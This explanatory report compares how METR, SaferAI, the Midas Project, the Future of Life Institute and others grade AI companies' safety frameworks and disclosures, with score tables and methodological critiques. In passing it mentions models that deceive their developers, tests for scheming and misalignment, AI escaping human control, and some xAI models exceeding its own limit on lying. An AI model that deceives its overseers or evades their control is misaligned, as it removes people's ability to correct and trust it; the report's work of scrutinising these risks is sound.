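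In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories in Anthropic's October announcement.

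Anthropic held a veto over the October review but redacted nothing. It redacted a great deal from the November review because METR's team had seen large amounts of raw internal data, while the October reviewers had worked from a single report, so there was far more to protect. A checker should read the redaction statement at the top of each METR assessment before relying on its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

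The November findings had an effect despite the redactions. NPR reported that they had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field had called for new regulation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that words like "verify" and "audit" suit this work yet. Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same internal evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts can't weigh those interpretations while the evidence stays private, so they have to decide how far to trust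 METR's judgement.

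## Grading the frameworks that the Seoul signatories published

The easiest Seoul promise to check is publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Judging the quality of a published framework is much harder. The Midas Project, the French nonprofit SaferAI and METR have all tried to describe or grade the frameworks, with quite different results.

### Who met the deadline

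The Midas Project launched a Seoul Commitment Tracker as the summit opened, covering the first 16 signatories. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the tracker's result: six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

By December 2025 there were 20 signatories, and METR's list put them in these groups:

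| Status in December 2025 | First 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework on severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Some other document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the first 16 signatories had met the commitments at least partly in February, and ten had a framework in December. These are probably the same ten companies. If so, none of the original signatories that missed the February deadline had a framework by December.

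Some counts give eight defaulters and others six because they classify the companies in the middle row differently. METR notes that IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, which clearly falls short of the promise. Samsung published a safety framework for "on-device" AI, which runs on a user's own phone or computer. If that framework focuses on severe risks, it counts and there are seven defaulters; otherwise there are eight.

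xAI met the date only with a draft, and its finished framework came six months late. The four late joiners had only days to comply, which would excuse 01.AI and MiniMax for missing the summit, but not for having published nothing by December.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still lists no public framework for Mistral or for Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Z.ai has also signed a set of Chinese safety commitments, but these are further promises rather than a framework. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have to give a framework to EU officials. Doing so privately would not fulfil a company's Seoul promise to publish one.

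### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project's tracker (2025) assessed whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitments. It also gave each company a letter grade. The tracker's author explained on a forum that the grades reflect the quality of the commitments as written and, where there is evidence, how the company has implemented them.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16 had not fulfilled every component, including Mistral AI, which had published nothing, xAI, which had a draft, and Meta, which had a finished framework. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

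The author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat the tracker as "one opinionated take". That is good advice for the letter grades, because another reader might give Anthropic a C, but it matters less for the factual finding that Mistral had published nothing.

Supporters of safety frameworks had hoped that companies would compete to have the best one, or that they would try different ideas and governments could write the ones that worked into law. The tracker's author saw little sign of competition and found that the policies differed mostly "in how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

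### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI uses a more demanding standard, taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It published its first ratings in October 2024, and xAI did worst (Chow, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). A second edition followed in July 2025, with 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by SaferAI's staff, uses the same criteria to score all 12 published frameworks.

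Under this standard, a company first states its risk tolerance, meaning the most harm it will accept and how probable that harm may be. It then chooses measures of how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, and links them with a rule. For example, if a model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, attempts to trick it into helping attackers must succeed less than 1% of the time. The company should explain why meeting the rule keeps the risk within its tolerance, and should pause if it can't meet the rule.

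The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A statement that the company "may consider" a measure scores lower than a commitment to take it. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the passage it thinks SaferAI misread.

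The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. Copying would help most in governance, where the median was 20% and such a company would score 75%. In risk analysis it would score only 28%, because there is little good practice to copy.

Stelling and colleagues found that no company stated both how severe and how probable a harm it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of this would be too high. They gave no framework more than 10% for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and they gave seven of the 12 frameworks zero for internal audit.

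A score of 34% is measured against a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Aviation built up its practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues hold AI companies to a similar standard anyway because, they argue, some AI accidents could be too large or irreversible to learn from.

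Some of the scores are open to dispute. xAI promised to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, which looks like a measurable target for safeguards against misuse. The study found no framework with a target of this kind, such as a refusal rate above 99%. SaferAI may have counted xAI's promise as a measure of how dangerous the model is. But the promise covered the whole system, including filters, so another scorer could reasonably have given xAI more credit.

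Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally suit SaferAI's criteria, so this doesn't show that the graders favoured G42. But it does make G42's third place weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google, which came just below it.

### Meta's framework under both standards

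The Midas Project found that Meta had not fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitments, but SaferAI ranked it fourth of 12. The table shows parts of the Seoul text alongside Meta's 2025 framework and the most closely related scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| What the Seoul text asks for | What Meta wrote | Closest SaferAI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | A list of catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons; risk is critical if a model would "uniquely enable" one | 75% for describing the outcomes; 50% for the thresholds |
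| Safeguards | At high risk, reduce the risk to "moderate levels"; at critical risk, restrict the model to a small number of experts and protect it from theft | 10% for the standard that protections against misuse must meet; 75% for the security standard; 10% for the security measures |
| A process for models that reach a threshold | Stop development if Meta can't reduce a critical risk | 50%, the joint highest |
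| Roles and accountability | Some provisions on accountability | 15% for governance as a whole |

Meta's detailed scenarios helped its grade the most. In one, an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Meta scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest of any company, and few rivals published similar scenarios.

Two qualifiers weaken Meta's framework considerably. If a rival's model could already carry out the break-in, Meta could argue that its own model didn't "uniquely" enable it, and the rival could make the same argument by pointing to Meta's model. Meta also promised to protect a critical-risk model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". One critic compared this to promising to write million-dollar cheques to anyone who asked, subject to the same condition. The comparison is harsh, since no company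 can promise perfect security, but Meta would decide what was commercially practicable, and an outsider could rarely show that it had decided wrongly.

Meta replaced this framework in April 2026, so the scores in the table reflect what Meta promised in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version adds loss of control as a risk area and describes risks in more detail. A risk now counts as high if releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, so a model can cross that threshold even if a rival's model is equally dangerous.

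### METR's survey, and why the results differ

METR's survey of common elements identifies nine elements, records which frameworks contain each one, and quotes the relevant passages alongside related parts of the EU code and SB 53. It doesn't grade the frameworks. METR has updated the survey as companies published more frameworks, and the December 2025 edition covers 12. The table compares its findings with SaferAI's scores.

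| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The six companies with all nine elements also have the six highest scores, though Microsoft's is tied. But their scores range from 18% to 34%, so a framework can cover every topic METR looked for and still lack most of the detail SaferAI wants. Google's framework, for example, contains thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only 10% for describing the harm Google would not accept, because it referred to "severe harm" without defining the term.

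METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. This does not necessarily breach the Seoul promise to set thresholds, because signatories could also define them by estimated risk, existing safeguards or the way people will use the model. Nvidia scores risks by likelihood, severity and observability, which might qualify. A checker should reread all three frameworks before calling them incomplete.

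The frameworks also differ in what they treat as a risk. Nvidia includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere includes insecure code and child sexual exploitation. METR counts both among its 12 companies, although their policies focus much less on catastrophe than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The three projects therefore measure different things. METR records whether a framework covers a topic, the Midas Project checks whether the company has delivered what it promised in Seoul, and SaferAI rates how closely the framework follows good risk management in other fields. None of them determines whether a policy would control the risk, though SaferAI comes closest. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A company could score well by setting a threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it, or by promising to hire an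 auditor who turned out to be incompetent.

Different judges can also reach different results with the same criteria. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria for one part of its index, but its own panel did the grading. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google a C and Meta a C-, which put Google ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI had scored Google one point lower than Meta. The panel read newer frameworks from both companies, which may explain the change, and SaferAI's one-point gap was too small to mean much anyway. SaferAI's study gives Meta's score for risk analysis as 27% in its tables and 30% in one passage.

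The same panel gave Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F, though neither had published a framework. The institute says Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. A check of the Seoul promise has to give both companies the same result, though considering regulation may be a sensible way to judge how safe a company is likely to be.

### Whether the grades reward good writing

SaferAI would not lower a company's score for writing an excellent policy and then ignoring it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share test results. A score can also be too low, because a company may do more than it writes down. Amazon scored highest for security measures, at 74%, after devoting nearly three pages to them and naming its encryption standards, while OpenAI scored 40%. The difference shows that Amazon published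 more detail, but not that Amazon's models are harder to steal.

The scores for Google and Meta are the best evidence for this objection. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' practices more broadly, gave Google 20% overall and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said in 2025 that Google did some good safety research but scored comparatively low because it made few solid commitments. SaferAI's ratings therefore can't show which of the two companies is safer.

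SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers. It later limited the ratings to frameworks because larger companies publish more and because a paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped. Anthropic and Google both scored lower in July 2025 than in 2024, but because the method had changed, the lower scores don't show that their policies got worse.

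The objection is right about safety but less convincing about accountability. Companies promised to publish frameworks so that outsiders would know in advance what they would do about a dangerous model, and a vague framework doesn't tell them, even if the company is careful in private. In California, a company can now also face penalties for ignoring its framework. How well a framework is written is therefore worth grading, as long as nobody quotes the result as a grade for the company. The objection applies less to the Midas Project's tracker because it considers implementation where there is evidence.

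Mistral objected that this kind of grading penalises open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It was responding to the Future of Life Institute's index rather than to SaferAI or the tracker. The objection has some force where criteria reward safeguards that a developer can't maintain once others have the model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta's framework covers open releases.

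Other companies defended their choices in the frameworks themselves. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft wrote that verbal thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. Cohere left out autonomous AI and nuclear weapons because it considered the studies of those dangers methodologically immature. Both companies' views of the state of the science are reasonable, but Cohere's argument could justify ignoring a danger until someone has measured it well, and a framework is supposed to prepare for dangers before then.

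Google argued in an early 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic made a similar argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification for the revision is a collective action problem, in which the level of risk depends on every developer and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows gradually with no clear threshold for stopping.

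The argument is serious, since a pause by one careful company might let a less careful one take the lead. But the Seoul signatories did not make their promise to hold back models whose risks stayed too high conditional on what their rivals did. Anthropic kept the separate promise to explain such changes publicly. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

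SaferAI's published study can't reflect any of this because it scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. It gave the company 50% for its commitment to pause, the joint highest score on that criterion. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4, the fifth since the one SaferAI graded. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but a recent grade can still be based on an old text. For example, the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets for summer 2026 list xAI's framework of August 2025, which xAI had revised in December and replaced on 30 June, days before the institute's index came out.

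## Scoring companies on what they did and reported

SaferAI graded what companies had written in their frameworks. Other researchers have scored what companies did, or at least what they reported doing, across many promises and practices. Their scorecards make companies easy to compare, but every score depends on choices that readers can easily overlook, including when the researchers stopped collecting evidence, whether companies could add to it, and what score a company gets if it has published nothing.

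### Turning eight pledges into 30 questions

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments of 2023: the 15 that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 items, using the commitments' own wording. The pledge to protect model weights, for example, became three items: whether the company has security controls specifically for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts access to staff who need it.

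The pledges rarely specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers wrote a test for each item. For instance, general cloud security does not count as protecting the weights, and a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report flaws) does not count as external red-teaming. A company scored 1 on an item if its public documents showed that it passed the test, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers used only what companies had deliberately disclosed by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents and used an AI search tool to look for others. The two scorers gave a source and a quotation for each score. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and the whole team discussed each of these until it agreed. The paper gives the reason for every final score.

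Wang and colleagues don't describe any step at which companies could comment on their scores. They argue that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. A company that published nothing about a pledge scored zero on it, even for the seven pledges that didn't require publication. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, instead asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. Companies' answers can include facts that no public document contains, but readers have to take the company's word for them.

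### The results

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Membership earned a company two of the 30 points, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that the company shared information with other companies and belonged to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points are worth about seven percentage points, a small part of the members' average lead of 34 percentage points over the other ten companies.

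The lowest average scores were 23% for protecting model weights, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 35% for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the pledge. At least one company passed each of the three items on model weights, so some disclosure was evidently possible, even though companies have good reason to keep some details of their security private.

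The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. This average is misleading because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced either, and the researchers gave those companies full marks.

The researchers seem to have changed their minds about how to score Palantir, which they did not consider a developer of frontier models. The paper's introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero on the pledge to protect model weights, but the results table gives it full marks. This change matches the difference between the average scores for that pledge, which is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the table. Palantir's overall score also appears as both 37% and 47%. Leaving out items that didn't apply to a company would have avoided the problem.

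A point also doesn't mean that a company's conduct as a whole was consistent with the pledge, because the researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when the company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta works with two child-safety organisations, so it got the point for protecting children, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

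### Public reporting, item by item

The average for public reporting was 64%, well above the overall average. The pledge became seven items, and companies did much better on some than on others:

| What the company had to report | Companies that got the point, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Unsuitable or prohibited uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Suitable uses | 12 |
| Effects on societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
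| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies earned 86% of the available points on the first four items and 35% on the last three. They have commercial reasons to describe what a model can do, and legal reasons to list prohibited uses. The last three items are the most useful to someone checking a safety promise.

Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for safety evaluations. To pass, a company had to report evaluations of severe risks, such as help with weapons or danger to children, and not just of toxicity and bias. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia had published safety results, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They scored zero, as did Palantir, for which the researchers found no safety evaluations.

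The average for the pledge can therefore be misleading. IBM and Nvidia scored 86% on public reporting and OpenAI only 71%, although OpenAI had reported tests for severe risks and the other two had not. OpenAI lost its points on limitations and suitable uses.

A report with little detail can get full credit on a yes-or-no item, and the researchers were not always consistent about how much detail they required. Amazon got the point for safety evaluations because it reported carrying out evaluations on weapons threats. Google got the point for limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it by listing the languages its model supported. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model discussed several safety challenges, but OpenAI did not get the point because the researchers wanted a comprehensive description. For Google's point on suitable uses, the researchers cited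 a model card for Gemma, a separate family of open models, instead of one for Gemini. These problems are small, and readers can find them only because the researchers published their reasons.

### Late reports under a yes-or-no item

The study doesn't score punctuality, so a report published months after a launch earns the same point as one published on the day. Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates this, although Google released it after the study's cut-off. A researcher who stopped collecting evidence on 15 April 2025, three weeks after the release, would have given Google a zero for safety evaluations. The first model card, published the next day, listed evaluations for severe risks but gave no results, so the score would then have depended on how strictly the researcher applied the test. The standard applied to Amazon might have allowed a 1. From 28 April, when Google published results, the score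 would clearly have been 1, even though the results came 34 days after the release.

Scores also depend on which model is assessed. For items about a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored only each company's flagship at the end of 2024. A company could therefore skip reports on several other models and still get full marks, even though the White House text promises a report for every significant new release within its scope. Under this method, the lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 would probably not have lowered OpenAI's score, because OpenAI soon had more capable models with system cards. The researchers also had to decide which model was the flagship, and for Google they chose Gemini 1.0, although the company had announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024.

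The researchers could add a second item on whether the report was available on release day, and apply both items to every major model released during the year. This would take much more work, but it would measure something closer to what the companies promised.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers fewer companies and more subjects. The first edition, in December 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. The fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine.

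To produce it, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It gave this evidence to seven outside experts, who graded companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas.

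The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions and the 2026 grades in the two areas most relevant to evaluations and documentation. The number in brackets is the score on which the overall grade is based, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
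| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | D- |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute calls OpenAI's grade a C+ in one passage of the full report.

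A company's grade may also change between editions for reasons other than its conduct. For 2026 the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel was slightly different. Meta's improvement does seem to partly reflect better documentation. In its report on Muse Spark, its 2026 flagship, Meta explains that the model reached the company's "high" threshold for chemical and biological risk before the company added safeguards.

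### What the panel learned about testing

The risk assessment area has six indicators. Three cover the company's own work: whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw out a model's full abilities, and whether it runs human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. The other three cover work by outsiders: independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties.

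The institute recorded which severe risks each company had tested its flagship model for, what the company concluded, and why. Anthropic and Google reported tests in all five areas on the grading sheets: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misalignment, and manipulation. OpenAI and Meta reported tests in every area except manipulation. xAI reported no tests for automated AI research. The institute found no tests in any of these areas for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai had published a score on a hacking benchmark, but not as part of a risk assessment.

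No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship the panel was grading. Anthropic had run two on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the graded model, and an outside laboratory had included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a trial with novices doing physical lab work. Developers replace their flagships every few months, so a slow trial may be out of date before the next edition of the index. Earlier trials therefore deserve some credit, though a reassuring result for an old model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

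The institute also sends companies a survey, which can produce information that model cards leave out. Five companies answered in 2026, and the grading sheets record whether each released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests. Four did, while Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after that round but described the changes in its documentation. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The testers therefore couldn't have warned the company about dangers to its own systems before its staff began using the model.

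All three leading companies got a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute ranked OpenAI first because that company tested for a broader range of risks and used more varied external testers. The grading sheets are therefore more useful than the letter grades for comparing the companies' testing.

### Cut-off dates, replies and silence in the index

The evidence for the 2026 edition ends on 3 June. The previous edition's evidence ended on 8 November 2025, so it missed Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* pointed out. Some of the 2026 evidence was also out of date. The grading sheets on xAI's testing cover Grok 4.1, although the company had published a card for Grok 4.20 eight weeks before the cut-off.

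Companies can add evidence through the survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute does not describe a stage for disputing grades before publication. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Participation is weak evidence of that influence, since a company may answer mainly to avoid a worse grade.

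Each reviewer decides how to score missing information. Where the institute found nothing about a company's testing, it enters "Not Mentioned" on the sheet. On whistleblowing, some reviewers saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there either. All three companies got an F for governance and accountability. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much each reviewer penalised the lack of evidence.

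Declining the survey can also lower a grade directly, because responding to it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The other indicators include adherence to the Seoul commitments and endorsement of an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that kept all its promises could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with a policy proposal.

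Axios noted that several of the panel's members share serious concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel sided against OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewers' views probably matter most in existential safety, where they had to judge whether a company had a credible plan for controlling future systems. No company got more than a D+ in that category. Their views matter much less when checking whether a system card contains a manipulation test, because anyone can look that up.

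### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on disclosure rather than safety. Its 100 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and effects. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, had also worked on the White House study, which borrowed its method from the index's first edition.

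The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 40 out of 100. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a significant fall from the previous year. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

However, the average is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The harder criteria and the two newcomers that scored 14 points each would have lowered the average even if no company had become more secretive.

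The researchers finalised the scores before October 2025, when Klyman took a job at Google. Companies had a larger part in this project than in the other two, because they could submit a report on their own flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven that did so: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The index gives companies credit only for information they disclose.

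Taking part in the scoring process can raise a company's score considerably. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that developers released new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators during the process, which accounted for much of that year's rise in scores. The disclosures were useful, but developers made them in answer to researchers' questions, so a high score doesn't show that a company informed the public when it launched the model.

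Many of the indicators have little to do with the White House or Seoul commitments. They include the copyright status of training data, the people who labelled it, and the environmental impact of building the model. A company could therefore gain many points by being open about its data without publishing a single test for dangerous capabilities, or keep its safety promises and score poorly because it won't discuss its data.

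The index covers risks and safeguards, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI shared no information about either. The researchers had scored Grok 3. By the time the index came out in December, xAI had published model cards for several later models, so the finding may well have been right about Grok 3 but was out of date as a description of the company.

### AI Lab Watch

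Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch was an early attempt by one person to score companies on a wide range of safety practices. Stein-Perlman also ran AI Safety Claims, a companion site about what companies concluded from their own safety tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025 and AI Safety Claims on 1 September 2025. The scores on AI Lab Watch therefore predate Gemini 3 Pro and the version of Anthropic's policy that dropped its commitment to pause.

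The institute's AI Safety Index still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research as evidence for its grades on existential safety. The institute has added later papers and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover.

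## Where the checks agree, where they conflict and how they go wrong

AI Lab Watch ranked Google above OpenAI in July 2025, while three other scorecards put OpenAI ahead. To help show why, the table below compares the companies using the main findings of the date and framework checks and all four sets of scores. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House pledges, and AI Lab Watch (2025) scored a broad range of safety practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the text of each framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute graded both promises and conduct.

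| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date checks | 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; later flagships on time | 23 days for Deep Research; no card for GPT-4.1; GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra on time | No launches compared | 42 days for Grok 4 and 49 for Grok 4.20; Grok 4.6 on time |
| Framework checks | First card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no severe-risk results | Probably lacked required safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrowed a security requirement eight days before a launch | Two of four models exceeded its own limit on lying |
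| Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | 77% | 83% | 80% | Did not sign the pledges |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 17% | 27% | 3% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 frameworks | 20% | 33% | 34% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | C (2.01) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) |

### Where the rankings agree

Anthropic comes first on three of the four scorecards and misses first place on the other by one item out of 30. xAI comes last on all three that cover it. The document checks support xAI's low ranking, since it had the longest delays and broke a numerical limit it had set for itself. The Future of Life Institute has ranked these four companies in the same order in its last three editions.

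These results are less independent than they look. The institute borrowed SaferAI's framework criteria and supporting evidence, as well as AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. All four scorecards also rely heavily on what the companies publish, so a company that misdescribed its tests could mislead all of them. Anthropic's first place doesn't show that it publishes on time, because none of the ten launches compared earlier was Anthropic's.

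### Why they diverge

AI Lab Watch ranked Google above OpenAI because of the categories it chose to score. OpenAI did better in the two categories closest to model documentation, assessing risks (32% to 29%) and sharing information about them (32% to 13%), so someone interested only in documentation would rank it first. Google made up the difference mainly with safety research (56% to 37%) and planning (26% to 0%). Google would still have led by about 20% to 15% if all seven categories had counted equally, so the weights don't explain the result.

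Google and xAI are far apart on AI Lab Watch and the institute's index, but only four points apart in SaferAI's study, which scores what companies promise rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues scored the two companies equally on identifying and analysing risks, and scored xAI higher on governance. xAI got 75%, the joint highest score, for its commitment to disclose risk assessments to the public, while Google got 25%. Yet xAI later took seven weeks to publish a card for Grok 4.20, while Google published its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about the time of launch. Both results can be right, because a company can promise to disclose information and then publish it late.

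xAI's overall F also needs some unpacking. In the three areas closest to documentation (risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing), the institute gave it a D-, a D and a D. The F grades were for current harms, existential safety and governance. A journalist who cited the overall grade as evidence about xAI's model cards would be overstating the case.

Survey responses and timing can also affect a developer's rank. xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the institute's last two editions, but in 2026 it also failed to answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, two months before xAI published its first same-day card of the year. Some of the fall may reflect worse conduct, but it's impossible to tell how much from the grades alone.

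### How often scorers agree

Of the four scorecards, only the White House study reports how often its scorers agreed. On average, they initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 items per company. One item separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and one separates Anthropic from Google, so the order of those three means very little.

The 75.6% agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because two scorers awarding points at random, at the final average rate of 53%, would have agreed about half the time. Against that baseline, the scorers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. Statisticians would usually call this moderate agreement, though Wang and colleagues describe it as substantial. The team's later discussions probably made the final results more reliable, but another team might have reached different results.

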